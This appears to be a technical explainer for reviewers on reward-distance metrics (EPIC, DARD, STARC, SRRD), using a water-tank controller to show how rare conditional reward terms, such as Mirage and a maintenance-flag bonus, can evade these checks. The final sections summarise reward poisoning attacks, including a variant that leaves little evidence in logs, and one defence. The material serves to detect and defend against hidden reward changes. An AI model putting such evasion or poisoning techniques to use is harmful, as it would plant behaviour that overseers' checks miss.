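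The method that learns from demonstrations trains a policy alongside the reward. In the first maze, these policies scored −5.4 and −5.1, while policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. A reviewer should therefore not take good behaviour from an existing policy as evidence that a new reward is safe to train on.

### A test on reward code

None of these comparisons involved a code patch. The closest test is in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which studied systems where a language model writes reward code, trains a controller and revises the code over several rounds. It measured the EPIC distance between the best reward from each round and the reference reward that came with the task. It covered four systems, ten robot-arm tasks and four simulated movement tasks.

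On the robot-arm tasks, the average distance was about 0.2 for three of the systems and 0.3 for the fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On the movement tasks, the distances ranged from 0.3 to 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards. The revisions generally didn't bring the code closer to the reference. On the robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of system and task and rose in 10.

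The distance also failed to predict how well the controllers did. Its rank correlation with the benchmark score was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the movement tasks, whereas a useful distance would have a clearly negative correlation. This doesn't contradict the regret bound. The robot-arm benchmark score counts successful episodes rather than the return under the reference reward, and the transitions came only from competent policies, which is narrower coverage than Gleave and colleagues recommend. Still, these were working reward programs, and their distances of 0.2 to 0.45 gave almost no indication of which would train a better controller, so a reviewer who gets 0.3 for a patch can't tell from that number whether to reject it.

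### Transitions that can't happen

When the draws are independent, EPIC gives weight to physically impossible transitions. In the tank, holding never leads to the low level and opening never leads to the normal level, so half the sampled transitions can't occur. In most plants, the share of impossible transitions is much larger. Nyanhongo and colleagues give the example of a ten-by-ten grid in which an agent moves one cell at a time. With four actions, there are 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and fewer than 400 of them can occur.

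Change 4's distance comes entirely from impossible transitions. On possible transitions, its canonical reward is +1.25 for holding and −1.25 for opening, which correlates perfectly with the original +1 and −1. If the coverage distribution includes only possible transitions, with both levels and both actions still equally likely, the distance falls from 0.12 to 0.

The same problem can make a harmless change indistinguishable from a harmful one. Suppose one change subtracts 2.5 from the reward for opening the valve, and another adds 2.5. The penalty reinforces holding, while the bonus makes it best to open at every step, with a regret of 200. With independent draws, EPIC gives both changes a distance of 0.43, because the action is then unrelated to the next level and the sign of the term doesn't affect the correlation. When only possible transitions are used, the distance is 0 for the penalty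 and 1 for the bonus.

Restricting the coverage distribution isn't always enough, because canonicalisation still averages over impossible transitions. Suppose a new line of reward code subtracts 10 if the controller holds at the normal level and the level drops anyway. This never happens in the tank's model, so the line has no effect on training. But it lowers the average reward for leaving the normal level from 0 to −2.5, and canonicalisation spreads that difference across transitions that do occur.

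| Added term | Distance, independent draws | Distance, possible transitions only | Best policy changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Change 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | yes |
| Change 4 | 0.12 | 0 | no |
| Charge of 2.5 for opening | 0.43 | 0 | no |
| Bonus of 2.5 for opening | 0.43 | 1 | yes |
| Charge of 10 for an impossible drop | 0.57 | 0.77 | no |

The line that never takes effect scores higher than Change 2 in both columns, and restricting the coverage makes its score worse.

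Learned rewards can also be inaccurate on impossible transitions, because the models are trained on real ones. This is the main objection to EPIC in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022). Gleave and colleagues' PointMaze results show the effect. When they drew states, actions and next states independently from the random policy's transitions, the distance for the reward learned from labels rose from 0.036 to 0.128. When they drew every coordinate at random, it rose to 0.398, although the reward hadn't changed.

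Reward code normally returns the value its author wrote, even for an impossible transition, so a reviewer doesn't face this kind of error. Gleave and colleagues also allowed such transitions because they may become possible in another environment. For example, if the real tank leaks, holding at the normal level sometimes leaves the tank at the low level, and the penalty of 10 then affects what the controller learns.

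## Distances that take the plant's dynamics into account

Half of the transitions that EPIC samples for the tank can't happen. These impossible transitions account for all of Change 4's distance and for the high score of a line that never takes effect. Three later distances, DARD, STARC and SRRD, rely more on the transitions that the plant actually makes.

### DARD: next states from a model of the plant

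In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe and colleagues keep EPIC's Pearson distance but change the canonicalisation. EPIC averages over next states from anywhere in the plant. DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) uses a transition model, which can be a simulator or a neural network trained on logged data, and averages over the next states that the model predicts:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

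Here A is a random action, S' is a state that can follow s, and S'' is a state that can follow s'.

Shaping still cancels. As in EPIC, the first two averages remove γΦ(s') − Φ(s), but they leave γ²E[Φ(S'')] − γE[Φ(S')]. The last average removes this remainder, which is why it requires rewards for moves from S' to S''.

From every state of the tank, holding leads to the normal level and opening leads to the low level, so all of these moves are possible. If the comparison also uses only possible transitions, the DARD distance is 0 for Changes 1 and 4 and 0.31 for Change 2. The penalty of 10 for a drop that never happens, which gave an EPIC distance of up to 0.77, gives a DARD distance of 0.

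In other plants, a move from S' to S'' may be impossible. Suppose a robot in a corridor can step left, step right or stay. When it steps from cell 5 to cell 6, S' is 4, 5 or 6 and S'' is 5, 6 or 7, so S' and S'' are more than one cell apart in three of the nine combinations. When it stays in cell 5, both are 4, 5 or 6, and they are more than one cell apart in two of the nine. If new code subtracts 9 for any move of more than one cell, to catch a faulty position sensor, the canonical reward rises by 3γ for the step and 2γ for staying. The distance can then be above zero, even though the robot never moves more than one cell at a time.

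### Two tests of DARD

Wulfe and colleagues designed DARD for learned rewards, which are unreliable on impossible transitions. They tested it in Bouncing Balls, where an agent steers to a goal among moving balls, and in Reacher, where a robot arm moves its tip to a target. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward on transitions from a random policy. Then they trained a controller on each reward and scored the controller with the true reward. The table gives averages over five repeats.

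| Reward | DARD, Balls | EPIC, Balls | Return, Balls | DARD, Reacher | EPIC, Reacher | Return, Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| True reward with shaping | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Same, but random noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Learned from labels, including impossible transitions | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
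| Learned from labels, real transitions only | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

Reward noise on impossible transitions did not harm the trained controllers, but it raised the EPIC distance to more than 0.5 in both tasks. In Reacher, EPIC also rated the reward learned from preferences as closer to the true reward than the one learned from labels, although controllers trained on the preference-based reward earned less than half as much. DARD ranked the two learned rewards correctly.

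The size of a DARD distance is harder to interpret. In Reacher, a distance of 0.064 accompanied a large loss compared with training on the true reward, while in Bouncing Balls a distance of 0.110 accompanied no loss. When the transitions came from an expert policy, the two Reacher distances rose from 0.050 to 0.184 and from 0.064 to 0.251. A cut-off chosen for one task or coverage distribution therefore wouldn't carry over to another.

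The original motive for DARD applies less to hand-written code. In a code review, the better reason to use DARD is that a line about impossible events has no effect on training, so it shouldn't dominate the score. In a further test that is closer to reward code, Wulfe and colleagues built 128 Reacher rewards by randomly weighting three hand-written terms: distance to the target, size of the action and a bonus for arriving. Small DARD distances generally went with high returns, but some rewards with small distances still trained poor controllers, apparently because the arrival bonus dominated and gave the learner too little guidance.

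DARD is less reliable when nearby transitions have almost equal rewards. It subtracts these rewards from each other, so small errors in a learned reward can make up most of the difference. In the PointMaze task from the EPIC experiments, a learned reward had a DARD distance of 0.195 and an EPIC distance of 0.015. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times longer, so that neighbouring rewards differed more, the DARD distance fell to 0.016.

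Errors in the transition model can also hide real differences between rewards. If a driving model never predicts collisions and the comparison data contain none, two rewards that differ only on collisions can get a distance of zero. Model errors can't make two rewards that differ only by shaping look different, because the shaping terms cancel under any model.

### STARC: canonicalise, normalise, measure

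Standardised Reward Comparison, or STARC, is a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues compute in three steps:

1. Canonicalise both rewards, so that any two rewards that differ only by shaping and S'-redistribution become identical.
2. Normalise each result by dividing it by its size, which removes positive scaling. A canonical reward of zero stays zero.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

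Their main canonicalisation uses the value function V^π(s), the expected return from state s when the controller follows a fixed policy π:

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')]

The average is over the next states S' that can follow action a in state s. The result is the advantage of a, which is how much more reward is expected from taking a once and then following π than from following π from the start. π can be any fixed policy, and Skalse and colleagues used one that acts at random.

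Shaping lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s) in every state, which cancels the added terms. Averaging over S' removes S'-redistribution, which EPIC and DARD leave in.

Under the tank's original reward, the random policy has value 0 in every state, so the canonical reward is +1 for holding and −1 for opening. Under Change 1, the policy's value is −5 at the normal level and 0 at the low level, so the canonical reward for holding at the normal level is 0.95 + 5 − 0.99 × 5 = 1. Under Change 4, the policy's value is −25 in every state, so the canonical reward is +1.25 for holding and −1.25 for opening. Dividing by 1.25 gives the original canonical reward, so the distance is 0.

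The version of STARC closest to EPIC measures both size and distance by root-mean-square. Its distance ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for opposite ones, and is about 1.41 for unrelated ones. If the canonical rewards average zero, this distance is twice their Pearson distance.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. The canonicalisation removes only shaping and S'-redistribution, and the normalisation removes positive scaling. These are the only three changes that preserve the policy ordering in a given plant.

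### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues also prove two guarantees for distances above zero. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under the original reward R₁ and the edited reward R₂, and let d be the distance between the rewards.

A distance is sound if a small value guarantees a small regret. Formally, there is a constant U such that, whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d

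The condition means that the edited reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁. The left side is the regret of moving from π₁ to π₂, and the bracket on the right is the range of returns from the worst policy to the best.

A distance is complete if a large value guarantees that a large regret is possible. There is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies has J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) and

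J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d

The definition also requires a distance of zero between two rewards that are both indifferent between all policies.

Both definitions cover all pairs of policies, so they also apply when training stops before it finds the best one. With Change 2, the bonus of 3 for recovering, always holding earns 100 under both the original and edited rewards. A policy that always opens at the normal level and holds about two-thirds of the time at the low level also earns 100 under the edited reward, but −20 under the original. The regret is therefore 120, which is the largest for any pair and more than the 100.5 for the new best policy.

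Every STARC distance is both sound and complete, but the constants can be large. The tank has eight combinations of state and action, and the proof of soundness gives a concrete limit in four steps:

1. After normalisation, the two canonical rewards differ by at most √8 · d, or about 2.83d, for any state and action.
2. Over a discounted run, the return of any policy therefore differs by at most 2.83d/(1 − 0.99) = 283d.
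3. If the edited reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, the regret is at most twice that, or 566d.
4. The canonical form of the tank's original reward already has size 1, so the limit needs no rescaling.

The STARC distance for Change 2 is 0.63, which limits regret to about 356. This is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 200 anyway. The limit becomes informative below a distance of about 0.35, whereas EPIC's full bound required a distance below 0.016, or about 0.03 on the STARC scale.

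A complete distance can be positive even when the best policy stays the same. With the recovery bonus cut to 1, always holding is still best, but the STARC distance is 0.24 because the order of the other policies changes.

The EPIC section showed that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret in every plant. STARC can give a lower bound on regret because it is defined for one plant. If the tank's valve is disconnected, for example, both actions have the same expected result, so the canonical form of the original reward is zero everywhere. The sign-reversed reward has the same canonical form, so the distance between the two rewards is zero.

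### Where EPIC and DARD go wrong

Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC is neither sound nor complete. EPIC does give an upper bound on regret, which they extend from the best policies to all pairs of policies. But this bound is proportional to the size of the rewards, while the harm from a bad change depends on the range of returns that policies can achieve.

The difference matters when most of the variation in a reward comes from events the controller can't influence. Suppose the tank's original code also adds 100 whenever the maintenance flag is on at the next step, which happens 1% of the time. This raises every policy's return by the same amount, so the range of returns stays at 200. Suppose an edit then reverses the signs of the level reward but leaves the flag reward unchanged. The best policy becomes the worst, but the EPIC distance is only 0.10 because both versions share the flag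 reward. If the flag reward were 1,000, the distance would be about 0.01.

EPIC is not complete because two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance and still rank all policies identically in every plant. The earlier edit that makes a reward 1 or 2 depending on the next state is an example.

The table compares the three distances on changes to the tank. EPIC uses independent draws, and DARD uses possible transitions. The flag is on 1% of the time.

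| Change | EPIC (0 to 1) | DARD (0 to 1) | STARC (0 to 2) | Policy ordering changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Change 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.63 | yes |
| Change 4 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Bonus of 2.5 for opening | 0.43 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Charge of 10 for an impossible drop | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Opening adds 99 if the flag is on next, −1 if off | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 | no |
| Level reward reversed, flag pays 100 in both versions | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2 | yes |

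Only STARC separates the harmless changes from the others in every row, but it depends on accurate transition probabilities. If the flag comes on 5% of the time instead of 1%, the STARC distance for the term that adds 99 or −1 goes from 0 to 2. A reviewer who isn't sure of such a probability should calculate the distance for several plausible values.

Skalse and colleagues also criticise DARD's canonicalisation. Its last average depends jointly on s and s', which no potential-based term can do, so the canonical reward may rank policies differently from the original reward. Applying the canonicalisation twice can give a different result from applying it once. They also point out that nobody had proved a regret bound for DARD.

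Their counterexample has three states and two actions. Both actions lead from state 1 to state 2, from state 2 to state 3 and from state 3 back to state 1. Two reward functions are zero on these transitions. On impossible transitions, the first is 1 for action 1 and the second is 1 for action 2. Every policy has zero return under both reward functions, so they produce identical policy orderings, but the DARD distance between them is positive. With all states and actions equally likely and γ = 0.9, the distance is about 0.998, almost the maximum.

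The counterexample relies on comparing the rewards on every pair of states, including pairs with no possible transition between them. Wulfe and colleagues allow any coverage distribution and used transitions from simulated runs in their tests. In this example, both canonical rewards would be zero on all such transitions, so the Pearson distance would be undefined. Restricting the coverage avoids the false alarm here, but it doesn't help with the robot in the corridor, where the canonicalisation itself introduces the impossible jumps.

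### Testing STARC on random plants

Skalse and colleagues tested how well 223 measures track regret. They generated random plants with 32 states and 4 actions, in which each action could lead to only about five of the states. For each plant, they drew 16 pairs of random rewards and moved from one reward in each pair to the other in 16 steps, which gave 49,152 comparisons across all plants. They calculated regret as the average loss from using each reward's best policy under the other reward, as a share of the range of returns.

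When root-mean-square was used for both size and distance, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC, compared with 0.618 without any canonicalisation. STARC's canonicalisation beat EPIC's in 40 of the 42 combinations of size and distance measures.

The choice of these measures mattered as much as the canonicalisation. STARC reached 0.873 with average absolute values instead of root-mean-square. DARD reached 0.861, slightly above the main STARC result, when its distance also weighted transitions by their probability. One poor combination reduced EPIC to 0.052.

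These tests are probably weak evidence of how well a distance handles a single added line of reward code. Moving step by step from one random reward to another usually changes the reward on both possible and impossible transitions, so the impossible ones still give useful information to a distance that includes them. A code change might affect only a few transitions, and the impossible ones might carry no information about its effect.

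### What the Reacher estimates mean for a threshold

Computing a STARC distance exactly requires the full list of states and transition probabilities. For larger plants, Skalse and colleagues suggest training a network to estimate V^π and estimating the rest from samples. Their Reacher experiment, discussed in the section on testing equivalence, shows how far such an estimate can be from the true distance.

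| Compared with the original reward | True distance | Estimate | Correlation implied by the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping added | 0 | 0.8968 | 0.60 |
| Second, less important target added | not known | 1.2570 | 0.21 |
| Random reward | about 1.41 | 1.3778 | 0.05 |
| Sign reversed | 2 | 1.706 | −0.46 |

Skalse and colleagues' explanation for the high estimates doesn't fit the reversed reward, whose estimate is too low. Noise that weakens every correlation fits the numbers better, because it pulls all estimates towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards.

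To pass harmless shaping in Reacher, a reviewer would have to set the threshold above 0.90. Unrelated rewards have a distance of about 1.41, which leaves a range of about 0.5 for everything from a small edit to an unrelated objective. If the same noise weakened the correlation for Change 2 in proportion, the estimated distance for Change 2 would be 1.02, compared with 0.90 for a harmless change. The noise would differ in another plant, so the reviewer would have to set a different threshold there.

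For reward code, the reviewer can avoid much of this noise by estimating V^π for the old and new code from the same simulated runs, if the simulator can start from any state. On each run, a shaping term adds up to −Φ of the first state, apart from a small remainder at the end. If the change is pure shaping, the two estimates therefore differ by almost exactly Φ, however noisy each one is, and the estimated distance is close to zero. If this isn't practical, the reviewer can add random shaping of a similar size to the old reward several times and measure the distance each time. A code change whose distance falls within the range of these measurements can't be told apart from harmless shaping.

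### SRRD: comparing rewards from a sparse log

Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating a value function takes repeated computation, which can add up to about as much as the policy training that these distances are meant to avoid. Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), doesn't require a value function. They designed it for cases where the only known rewards are those recorded in a log of transitions.

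Missing transitions disrupt EPIC's averages. Nyanhongo and colleagues took eight states with a constant reward of 1, added random shaping 1,000 times and canonicalised the same transition each time. The canonicalised reward should be the same every time. Its standard deviation was 0 with all transitions in the log, 2.84 with about a third missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

SRRD starts from averages over states that appear in the log. S₁ stands for the states that follow s', S₂ for those that follow s, S₃ for all states where a transition starts and S₄ for all states where one ends. Replacing EPIC's averages with these would leave some shaping behind:

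γ²E[Φ(S₁)] − γ²E[Φ(S₄)] + γE[Φ(S₃)] − γE[Φ(S₂)]

Four further averages cancel this remainder. They use S₅, the states that follow S₁, and S₆, the states that follow S₂. The complete canonical form is the reward itself plus

E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

In the first five averages, the second set of states follows from the first, so the log probably contains many of the transitions. The last two averages combine states that may not follow one another. But S₄ includes all of S₁, and S₃ includes all of S₂, so the log should contain at least some of the transitions used in them.

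Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper limits on the shaping that remains after canonicalization, relative to the size of the canonical reward. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward, the limits are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. The proof assumes that the log contains nearly all the transitions from the first set of states to the second. The measure also divides by the number of terms in the canonical form, which favours SRRD because it has eight.

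Tests in two tasks on 20-by-20 grids compared logs of a reward and a shaped version of it, for which the correct distance is 0. SRRD's distance approached 0 with fewer logged transitions than DARD's or EPIC's. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the logs covered less than 10% of all combinations however many runs they contained, and EPIC did little better than using no canonicalisation.

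The distances were also used to identify which of several agents a reward belonged to, in 28 combinations of task and reward type. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of them and than DARD in 24. In the game StarCraft II, with shaped game scores as the reward, SRRD's accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 69.5% for DARD and 67.4% for EPIC. These results show that SRRD can group similar rewards, but the experiment didn't test whether the distance predicts regret.

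A reviewer who can run both versions of the code on any transition has no missing rewards, so SRRD loses its main advantage. SRRD could still be useful when the reward depends on readings available only while the plant is running, such as contact forces.

### The four distances side by side

| Distance | What it ignores | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping, positive scaling, constants | Both rewards on any transition, including impossible ones | An upper limit on regret that scales with the size of the reward, given adequate coverage; no lower limit |
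| DARD | Shaping, positive scaling, constants | Both rewards and a transition model | Distance zero for rewards that differ only in what it ignores; no proven limit on regret |
| STARC | Shaping, positive scaling, constants, S'-redistribution | Both rewards, samples from the plant and the value function of one policy | In a finite plant, upper and lower limits on worst-case regret; zero only if the policy ordering is the same |
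| SRRD | Shaping, positive scaling, constants | A log of transitions with both rewards | An upper limit on regret; less leftover shaping in sparse logs, under the assumptions of the proof |

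## Why rare conditional terms can escape a distance

A reward distance is an average over many transitions. If an added term is zero on almost all of them, it barely changes the average, even when the controller's behaviour depends on it. Gleave and colleagues showed this with Mirage, a reward they built to defeat EPIC and similar methods.

### A reward that differs in one small region

Mirage is a reward for PointMaze, a task in which an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. It equals the true reward except near one spot, where it gives more than the goal does. The spot is on the other side of the wall, far from where the agent starts. An agent moving at random rarely gets there, and an expert heading for the goal is even less likely to pass it.

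Controllers trained on Mirage scored −30.4 in the original maze and −29.1 with the wall moved, while those trained on the true reward scored −5.2 and −6.6. The Mirage controllers presumably headed for the spot instead of the goal. The table compares the EPIC distances of two rewards from the true reward: Mirage and the reward learned from labels. Controllers trained on the learned reward did about as well as those trained on the true reward.

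| Source of the transitions | Mirage | Learned from labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| Expert policy | 0.00005 | 0.034 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.397 | 0.026 |
| Random policy, with states, actions and next states drawn independently | 0.042 | 0.128 |
| Every coordinate drawn at random | 0.00006 | 0.398 |
| Random policy confined to a small square away from the goal | 0.00003 | 0.705 |
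| Policy that goes to the corner opposite the goal | 0.00005 | 0.206 |

In six of the seven rows, the reward that ruins the controller has a smaller measured distance to the true reward than the one that works. With the expert policy, Mirage's distance to the true reward is the same as the estimated distance between the true reward and itself.

The estimate for the random policy was also unstable. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.0035 to 0.0352, a tenfold range, while the interval for the reward learned from labels was 0.0355 to 0.0361. Both came from 30 repeats with 32,768 transitions each. A few chance visits to the spot probably account for most of Mirage's average. A wide spread between repeats is a useful warning sign, but that sign is absent if no repeat reaches the spot.

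The two simpler methods that Gleave and colleagues tested had a similar problem. With the random policy, NPEC also placed Mirage closer to the true reward than it placed the reward learned from labels. Episode return correlation did better with that policy, giving Mirage a distance of 0.035 and the two good learned rewards distances of 0.010 and 0.025. But with the expert policy, it gave Mirage a distance of almost exactly zero.

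The mixture worked because it switched between the expert and the random policy, with a 5% chance of switching at each step. The expert often took the agent round the wall, and the random policy then took it off the direct path to the goal. This success depends on the layout of the maze, and the same mixture could miss a spot elsewhere. Gleave and colleagues say that any black-box test of a reward "only has predictive power on transitions visited during testing".

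Training did reach the spot, because a learning algorithm optimizes for high reward and a sampling policy does not. A reviewer who trained a controller on Mirage and watched it would have noticed the problem. But this check only works if the controller can trigger the condition through its own actions, and the tank's controller can't switch on the maintenance flag.

### How the score of Change 3 shrinks

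Change 3 adds 10 for opening the valve while the maintenance flag is on. We calculate its EPIC distance by drawing the state, action and next state independently. Both levels and both actions are equally likely, and the flag is on in a fraction p of the states.

The canonical form of the original reward is +1 or −1, depending on the next level. Change 3 raises the average reward for leaving a flagged state by 5. Canonicalisation subtracts this average when the controller leaves such a state and adds 0.99 times the average when it enters one. Change 3 therefore adds the following to the canonical reward:

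- +5 for opening and −5 for holding, if the flag is on in the current state;
- +4.95 if the flag is on in the next state;
- −4.95p on every transition, which keeps the mean at zero.

None of these amounts depends on the next level, so they only add noise to the comparison with the original reward. The mean square of the new canonical reward is

V = 1 + 25p + 24.5p(1 − p)

and its correlation with the original is 1/√V. At p = 0.01, V is about 1.49, the correlation is about 0.82 and the distance is 0.30. The table gives the distance for four values of p, with two other quantities that the next two subsections explain.

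| Share of states with the flag on (p) | EPIC distance | Chance that one estimate misses the flag | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | about 0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | about 0 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.035 | 0.14% | 0.02 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0035 | 94% | 0.0002 |

For small p, the distance is about 3.5√p. The correlation depends on the average squared difference between the rewards, which is proportional to p, and the Pearson distance takes a square root. Making the flag 100 times rarer therefore makes the distance 10 times smaller.

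Change 4, the harmless penalty for valve wear, has a distance of 0.12. Change 3's distance falls below that when the flag is on in fewer than about one in 790 states. At p = 0.0001, any threshold low enough to catch Change 3 also rejects Change 4.

When the comparison includes only possible transitions, the distance for Change 4 drops to 0, but some other harmless terms still have a larger distance than Change 3. One is a bonus of 10 whenever the flag is on at the next step, which is harmless because the controller can't influence the flag. At p = 0.0001, this bonus has a distance of 0.05, while Change 3 stays at 0.035. DARD gives the same two values.

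STARC separates these two terms because it removes rewards that the controller can't influence. The flag bonus scores exactly 0. The score for Change 3 depends on how the reviewer weights the states. If the weights follow how often each state occurs, the score is about 0.05 on STARC's scale of 0 to 2 when p = 0.0001, which is far smaller than the error of 0.90 in the Reacher estimate for pure shaping.

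If all eight combinations of state and action have equal weight, as in the earlier STARC calculations for the tank, Change 3 scores 1.74 however rare the flag is. Equal weights stop the flag's rarity from lowering the score, but they require a complete list of the states. They can also overstate a change, since 1.74 is close to the maximum even when the average loss is tiny.

### Missing the condition altogether

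The distances above are exact, but in a large plant the reviewer estimates them from a sample, which may not contain the condition at all. Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 transitions per repeat, which gives 65,536 current and next states. If these are drawn independently, about seven have the flag on at p = 0.0001. At p = 0.000001, 94% of such samples have no state with the flag on and give an estimate of exactly zero for Change 3. Thirty repeats would all give zero 14% of the time.

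When a sample contains one flagged state, the estimate jumps to about 0.014, four times the true distance of 0.0035. So at this p, no single estimate is close to the true distance.

A training run usually covers far more steps than a reviewer's sample. At p = 0.000001, a run of three million steps, the length Khabibullaev and Dandekar used, has a 95% chance of triggering the flag at least once and would trigger it about three times on average. Whether a handful of such rewards changes the policy depends on the algorithm. A learner with a separate table entry for each state might change its choice after a single try, while a neural network's choice might not change at all. If the flag never comes on during training, Change 3 doesn't affect what the controller learns, though the controller may learn the behaviour in a longer run.

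### Average regret and regret when the condition holds

EPIC's small distances are correct, because the two rewards lead to almost the same result on average. When the flag is on for one step in 10,000, the best policy under Change 3 opens only on that step, and the regret of 200p is 0.02.

When the flag becomes 100 times rarer, regret falls by a factor of 100, but the distance falls only by a factor of 10. The distance for Change 3 at p = 0.0001 is therefore too high as a measure of average harm.

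But this average assumes that the flag keeps coming on at the same rate. If it stays on in operation, because of a long shutdown or a faulty signal, the controller opens the valve at every step. The regret is then 200, the whole range from best to worst. If the flag stays on for only 100 steps, the controller still loses 200 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 127, counting from the moment the flag comes on.

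So Change 3 has an average regret of 0.02 and a regret of 200 when the flag stays on. A distance weighted by normal frequencies can only reflect the average. That may be enough for a controller that chooses between two equally safe valves, but the average is the wrong quantity to review if opening a valve during maintenance could hurt someone.

Mirage is worse than Change 3 in this respect because its controllers can reach the condition themselves. The tank would have the same problem if it had a button that kept the level normal for one step and switched the flag on permanently. Starting with the flag off, the best policy under Change 3 would press the button and then open forever. It would earn about 892 under the edited reward and −98 under the original, a regret of 198 in normal operation. If the reviewer sampled a period when nobody pressed the button and the flag was on in one state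 in 10,000, the EPIC distance would be only about 0.03.

A condition's rarity in old data isn't evidence that it will stay rare, because training on the new reward favors bringing the condition about. The reviewer has to check whether the controller can do so.

### What happens to the regret bound

EPIC's regret bound already accounts for this difference through K, a factor that depends on how well the sample covers the best policies' transitions. If the flag comes on equally often in the plant and in the sample, K is still 8, and the bound at p = 0.0001 is about 450, more than twice the largest possible regret.

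An intermediate step in Gleave and colleagues' proof gives a tighter limit for Change 3. This limit is the average absolute difference between the two rewards before canonicalisation, multiplied by 2K/(1 − γ). Change 3 adds 10 to a share p/2 of the sampled transitions, so the average difference is 5p and the limit is 8,000p. At p = 0.0001 the limit is 0.8, much closer to the actual 0.02. It is of little use for changes that include shaping, because the shaping counts as a difference.

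Now suppose the flag stays on in operation but is on in only a share p of the sampled states. From the second step onwards, the controller always opens at the low level, with the flag on before and after. Independent draws produce this transition with probability p²/8, so K must be at least 8/p². At p = 0.0001, K is 800 million and the bound is about 45 billion, while the tighter limit is still 80 million.

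The bound therefore loosens as the distance shrinks. Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.0001, the distance falls from 0.62 to 0.035, while the bound for a flag that stays on rises from about 32,000 to 45 billion. If the sample contains no flagged states, no finite K is large enough. The theorem still holds in all these cases, but a reviewer who reads only the distance can't tell that the bound has become useless. Working out K also requires predicting which transitions the new policy will make, which is hard without knowing about the condition.

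### What research on reward poisoning adds

In a reward poisoning attack, an attacker alters the rewards during training so that the agent learns a policy the attacker has chosen. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) models an attacker who knows the whole environment and looks for the smallest change to the rewards that makes the target policy better than every other by a set margin.

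They prove that such a change exists for any target policy, as long as every policy visits every state. The tank doesn't meet this condition, because a controller that always holds never reaches the low level. They also give upper and lower limits on the size of the smallest change. Both limits grow with the advantage that policies differing from the target in a single state have over it, so a target that is already nearly the best needs only a small change.

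The same single-state comparisons are enough to check whether the target is the best policy. For a plant with four states and two actions, that means 4 comparisons instead of 15. The saving is much larger in larger plants, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

The original results cover agents that maximise average reward per step. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) extends them to discounted returns and to attackers who can also alter the transition probabilities. It also studies agents that learn during the attack. One version of the attack does not change the rewards for the target policy's actions. Once the agent has learned that policy, it rarely receives an altered reward, so a log of the finished controller contains very little evidence of the attack.

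For a reviewer, the existence result means that every unwanted behaviour, however strange, has a reward change that produces it, so only the size of the change is left to consider. The poisoning papers measure that size differently from EPIC. They combine the changes over all state-action pairs without weighting them by frequency. Change 3 makes two changes of 10, one at each level, so its root-sum-of-squares size is 14.1. That size stays the same as the flag becomes rarer, while the EPIC distance falls towards zero. A change that is small by the papers' measure therefore may not have the smallest EPIC distance, and the papers' lower limits on attack size don't give a lower limit on EPIC distance.

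An unweighted limit on size would catch Change 3 at any p, but it could also flag harmless shaping, which is the weakness EPIC was designed to remove. Change 1, for example, is harmless but has a size of about 9.9 on the same measure. To avoid this problem, the reviewer would have to subtract the closest potential-based term and then measure what is left.

### A defence that assumes the smallest attack

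*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) considers an agent that sees only the altered rewards but has to choose a policy that does well under the true ones. The defence assumes that the attacker makes the smallest change that puts the target policy ahead of each rival policy by at least a chosen margin. Rival policies that trail by exactly that margin are therefore suspicious, because the true reward may have favoured them.

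The defence picks the policy with the highest worst-case score across all the true rewards that such an attack could have changed into the altered one. A computer can do this efficiently for a plant with a short list of states. The chosen policy's true score is guaranteed to be at least as high as its score under the altered reward, while the true score of the attacker's target policy can be arbitrarily low.

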